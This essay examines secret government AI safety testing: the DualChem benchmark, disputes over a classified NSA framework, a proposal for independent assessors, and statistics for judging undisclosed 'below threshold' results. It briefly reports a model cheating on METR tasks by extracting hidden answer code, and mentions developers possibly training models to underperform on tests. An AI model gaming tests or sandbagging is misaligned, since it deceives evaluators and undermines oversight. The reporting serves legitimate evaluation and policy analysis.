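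CAISSI's work reached the public once that autumn, when the company Scale AI announced DualChem on 28 October. DualChem is the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center, which began in February 2025. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject and that Scale tested about 30 models.

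Scale said that models typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly and the best about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap between the best models and the typical one. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was also differed considerably from the experts' ratings. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered.

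DualChem is a held-out test, so other scientists cannot check its answer key or the experts' ratings of danger. Scale's researchers also wanted to know how much a model helps a novice, which a count of correct answers measures only indirectly. To measure it directly, they would have to compare what novices can do with and without the model.

DualChem shows that the government can support public work on a sensitive subject without releasing the dangerous material. But it does not replace the earlier assessments, in which a government body published findings about particular models under its own name.

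More rules may follow. In October the president set up a Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials with 120 days to report to him on AI risks and standards for advanced models, among other subjects. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the group's reported charter raises the question of whether companies should have to tell the government about security breaches. In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and incoming committee leaders promised to investigate AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes a bill, still under revision on 1 December, that would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models. The new committees may learn more than Protect Democracy did, because the exemptions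 in the Freedom of Information Act do not apply to Congress.

### The reasons for secrecy, and the doubts

The government has said little publicly about why it needs this much secrecy, but there is a good case for some of it. Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy and criticizes the order, acknowledges that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. If the NSA tests whether a model can find an unrepaired flaw, the test question itself shows how to carry out an attack. Developers who had seen a test could also train their models to do badly on it, to keep them below the threshold.

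A Semafor columnist offered another defense of the administration. He thought people should not fear that the government was hiding something, because there was not yet much to hide. In his view, companies know more about AI safety than officials do, nobody can certify a model as safe, and the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. Some of those capabilities would be useful for attack or defense, and he thought officials would want to keep them private anyway.

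He may be right that the framework contains little, which would fit its length of seven pages. But if it holds few secrets, publishing it would do little harm, and the government's warning of grave damage would be hard to reconcile with its contents.

Hickok's objections are mostly about accountability. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to Congress's auditors. Small companies and academics cannot know where the threshold is, or whether officials apply it consistently. Developers who lack a clearance may not learn their own model's score. She also doubts that foreign governments will trust a spy agency to certify the AI systems they buy. In June she predicted that nobody would obtain the criteria or the results through freedom-of-information requests. So far she has been right, although Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced the index.

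Hickok compares the order unfavourably with drug approval and car testing, for which the government publishes its criteria. The comparison is fair for the criteria but less so for the tests, because an AI model could be trained on published questions, and some questions could help people commit crimes. Crash tests don't carry these risks. Officials could still publish what the tests cover and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret, as professional examiners do.

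Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for mistakes that openness could prevent. She represents one side in the case, and the records released so far contain no evidence of corruption. Her point about mistakes is easier to defend, because outsiders have often found mistakes in secret work.

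Nobody seems to have measured how the secrecy has affected public trust. In a poll that CBS News reported in September, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure that people use AI appropriately. But the question was about policy in general. Respondents may have been thinking of jobs or the president, and many had probably never heard of the framework. To isolate the effect of secrecy, pollsters would have to compare people's trust in a published government test with their trust in a secret one.

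### A proposal for federally funded assessors

On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed a way to check the classified benchmark without publishing it. In it, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role when it tested bombs and judged the safety of the fallout.

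Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work. She suggests four, including Lincoln Laboratory at MIT and a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and do not need money from the companies whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

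She also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, publish criteria for trusted partners. This is the easier half of the plan, because requiring partners to run a power grid or a hospital, for example, would not reveal any test questions or customer lists. Companies could also see whether officials had applied the criteria fairly.

The assessors would be much more independent of the AI companies than METR is, but not very independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and these relationships do help with speed. But Lincoln Laboratory also supplied some of the experts who approved the disputed missile-defense software in the 1990s, and secrecy then prevented MIT from investigating a complaint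 about their work.

Government scientists can correct each other if they are independent enough. Los Alamos could correct Livermore's claims about the X-ray laser because it had its own managers, instruments and nuclear tests, even though the same department paid for both laboratories. Assessors under Liu's plan would likewise need access to the models and permission to write new tasks, instead of a file of the NSA's results to approve. They would also need the right to say publicly that they disagreed with the NSA, even if they could not say why.

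## What an outsider can infer from a safety result whose evidence is secret

When a government or company announces only that a model is "below the threshold", an outsider can still work out how much the announcement should change her mind if she has a few numbers. UK AISI has published some of these for its own tests, so she can practise on real results.

### Three runs out of ten, then six

One of UK AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of the model had finished it in 6 of 10.

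The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten runs are too few to establish that. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. In the exact version, the upper limit is the true rate that would produce this few successes or fewer 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the true rate that would produce this many or more 2.5% of the time.

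| Successes | Exact 95% interval for the true rate | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | UK AISI, first version |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | UK AISI, newer version |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | Illustrative |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 4% | Illustrative |

Overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference, so it is better to compare the two results directly. If the versions were equally able and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, there would be a 37% chance of a gap of three or more. With 30 runs each and the same proportions, the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed would be about 4%.

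Even so, the newer version may well be better. A reader who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would now put the chance of an improvement at about 90%. The newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which the earlier version had never finished. An official could honestly describe the 20 runs of The Last Ones as showing either a doubling or no significant change, and a reader would need the counts to see why both descriptions are accurate.

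For a test in which every run fails, the upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of runs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. (Testers who need only the upper limit can assign the whole 5% of error to it, which lowers the limits to 26% for ten runs and 3% for a hundred.) Suppose the danger threshold is a 10% success rate. A hundred failures would support the claim that the model is below it and ten would not, but either result could be reported as "below the threshold".

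The usual error bars are misleading in this case because they are based on the variation between runs. If every run fails, there is no variation, and the error bars shrink to zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend either the Wilson interval, which is an approximation, or a Bayesian interval, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that Wilson intervals did well on small tests. For no successes in ten runs, the upper limit is 28% with the Wilson interval and 31% with the exact one, so the choice of method matters much less than the number of runs.

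All these formulas assume that the runs are independent. If testers make a hundred questions by writing ten variants of each of ten puzzles, and the model always does equally well on every variant of a given puzzle, they have only ten independent results. A hundred failures would then leave the upper limit at 31%.

### Conditions and scoring

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct a fault in the test. On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a simulated network with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs and the older one in all 11 that it completed. Succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs implies a true success rate of at least about 74%.

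That success rate was measured from an easier starting point than the testers had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a router fault let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A thousand more runs on the same network would have measured the success rate more precisely, but still from the easier starting point. Readers can allow for the fault only because the institute disclosed it.

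Testers can also make a model look weaker than it is by limiting how much text it may process. UK AISI normally sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text) on its shorter hacking tasks. Within that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest of these tasks. It solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed the limit.

The scoring rule can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model could complete half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon three ways.

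| What METR did with cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

If a regulator had set a limit of, say, 24 hours, the model would have been below it under the first rule and above it under the other two. A model that steals the answer has not done the programming task, but the ability to steal answers would be useful to an attacker. Discarding the attempts avoids deciding whether stealing counts as success, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks.

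METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. Readers of the post can see that the answer depends on a decision about cheating. If METR had reported only whether the model passed, it would still have had to make that decision, but readers would not have known about it.

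METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These should help evaluate the most capable models, but open-ended work is harder to score.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that a reader knows the model passed and trusts the count. How likely is the model to be dangerous anyway? That depends on three things: how likely danger seemed beforehand (*π*), the share of dangerous models that the test catches (*c*), and the share of safe models that it wrongly flags (*f*). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passed is dangerous is

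*π*(1 − *c*) / [*π*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)]

The next table gives illustrative figures for 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous, and a test that flags 10% of safe models.

| Test | Dangerous models reported as passing | Safe models reported as passing | Chance that a reported pass is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of dangerous models | 20 | 720 | 3% |
| Catches 50% | 100 | 720 | 12% |
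| Catches 90%, but 30% of failures are reported as passes | 74 | 744 | 9% |

A pass on the better test should lower the reader's estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to about 3%, while a pass on the weaker test should lower it only to 12%. If she does not know which test the developer used and thinks each equally likely, her estimate should be about 8%.

The last row shows how selective reporting can undo most of the advantage of a good test, even if nobody lies. If a developer can test a dangerous model three times and publish the best result, the model's chance of passing rises from 10% to 27%, assuming the attempts are independent. Readers could correct for that if the developer told them how many times it had run the test.

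Readers also begin with different estimates of the risk. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being dangerous would lower that to 10% after a pass on the better test, and to 36% after a pass on the weaker one. If the quality of the test is secret, a critic and a supporter of the company can reasonably keep disagreeing after hearing about the same pass.

Even the testers don't know the catch rate exactly. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the example of a program that finds 264 of 300 known cases, or 88%. With that many cases, the true rate is probably between about 84% and 91%.

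Nobody has 300 models already known to be dangerous. Testers might instead train ten models to misbehave and see how many the test catches. If it caught nine, they could report a catch rate of 90%, but the exact confidence interval would run from 56% to nearly 100%. At the bottom of that range, a model that passed would have an 11% chance of being dangerous instead of 3%. The ten trained models might also be easier to catch than one that became dangerous by accident, and the interval does not account for that.

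### Five reviewers or a hundred

Outsiders who cannot see the test may have to rely on reviewers who can. If each of *n* reviewers independently has a chance *q* of finding a serious flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Nobody has measured *q* for AI safety reviews, so any value assigned to it is illustrative.

- Five reviewers who each have a 10% chance find the flaw 41% of the time.
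- A hundred outsiders who each have a 2% chance find it 87% of the time.
- Five reviewers with deep access, who each have a 40% chance, find it 92% of the time.

A small group can therefore do as well as a large one if its members see much more. Matching the five reviewers with deep access would take 127 outsiders. But a company should not expect the same result from five people who are given a summary and a week to read it. Together, the five with deep access and the hundred outsiders would find the flaw 99% of the time.

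These calculations depend heavily on reviewers missing flaws independently of one another, an assumption that can easily fail. Suppose the five reviewers' shared training leads them all to overlook half of all serious flaws, and each has an 80% chance of spotting any flaw in the other half. Each reviewer still finds 40% of flaws on average, but the group finds only 50% instead of 92%, and adding more people with the same training would hardly help.

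Working for the same employer has a similar effect, because colleagues read the same internal reports, defer to the same experts and know which criticisms will annoy management. Reviewers from different organisations can also lose their independence if they all hope for another invitation from the same company, or if it gives them all the same selection of documents. If every reviewer uses the same AI model to read the transcripts, they may all miss whatever it misses.

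A hundred outsiders can also share a blind spot, and under the same assumption about flaws, that would reduce their chance of finding one from 87% to 49%. But people from many countries, employers and disciplines are less likely to overlook the same things, which is a better argument for open review than the number of reviewers alone.

### Keeping the questions secret

Test developers nonetheless have a strong scientific reason to hide test items, because models trained on published ones score too high, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a test's problems unaided but has memorized the answers to 30% of them. It will score 30% + (70% × 40%) = 58%, and a reader will think it much more capable than it is.

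Contamination of this kind causes false alarms on tests of dangerous skills and false reassurance on tests of safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse the exact requests in a published safeguard test, while the model still answers them when they are reworded. In both cases, the score no longer indicates how the model will handle a new problem.

Held-out tests reduce the risk of contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions during training, and they can also help detect it. For example, testers can write 200 similar questions, publish half and keep the rest private. If a model later scores 58% on the public half and 40% on the private half, memorization is a likely explanation, because a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

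A private test can still contain mistakes. The Russian technology article *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (October 2026) described a test of 50 unpublished physics problems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The physicists at first marked several of its answers wrong, but after consulting other experts they found that their own solutions were wrong. Accuracy changed little when they cut off the models' internet access, but they could not completely rule out the influence of training data.

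The reasons for hiding test questions, such as keeping models from memorizing the answers, are also reasons to let somebody independent inspect them. They don't justify hiding the number of runs, the model version, the limits on computing, the scoring rule or the error rates. Disclosing that testers ran a model ten times, for example, doesn't help it memorize an answer. Outsiders can also do useful work with results alone. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates METR's estimates for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

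Publishing an overall error rate, such as a filter missing 5% of dangerous requests, would help an attacker only slightly, since he could find out by trying that some requests get through. A breakdown by type of request would show him which types the filter misses most often, so testers have good reason to keep it confidential. They could still give the breakdown to reviewers and publish the overall rate with its uncertainty interval.

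However, outsiders cannot judge an interval without the evidence behind it. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from the public report, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers could not check whether the range should have been wider or narrower.
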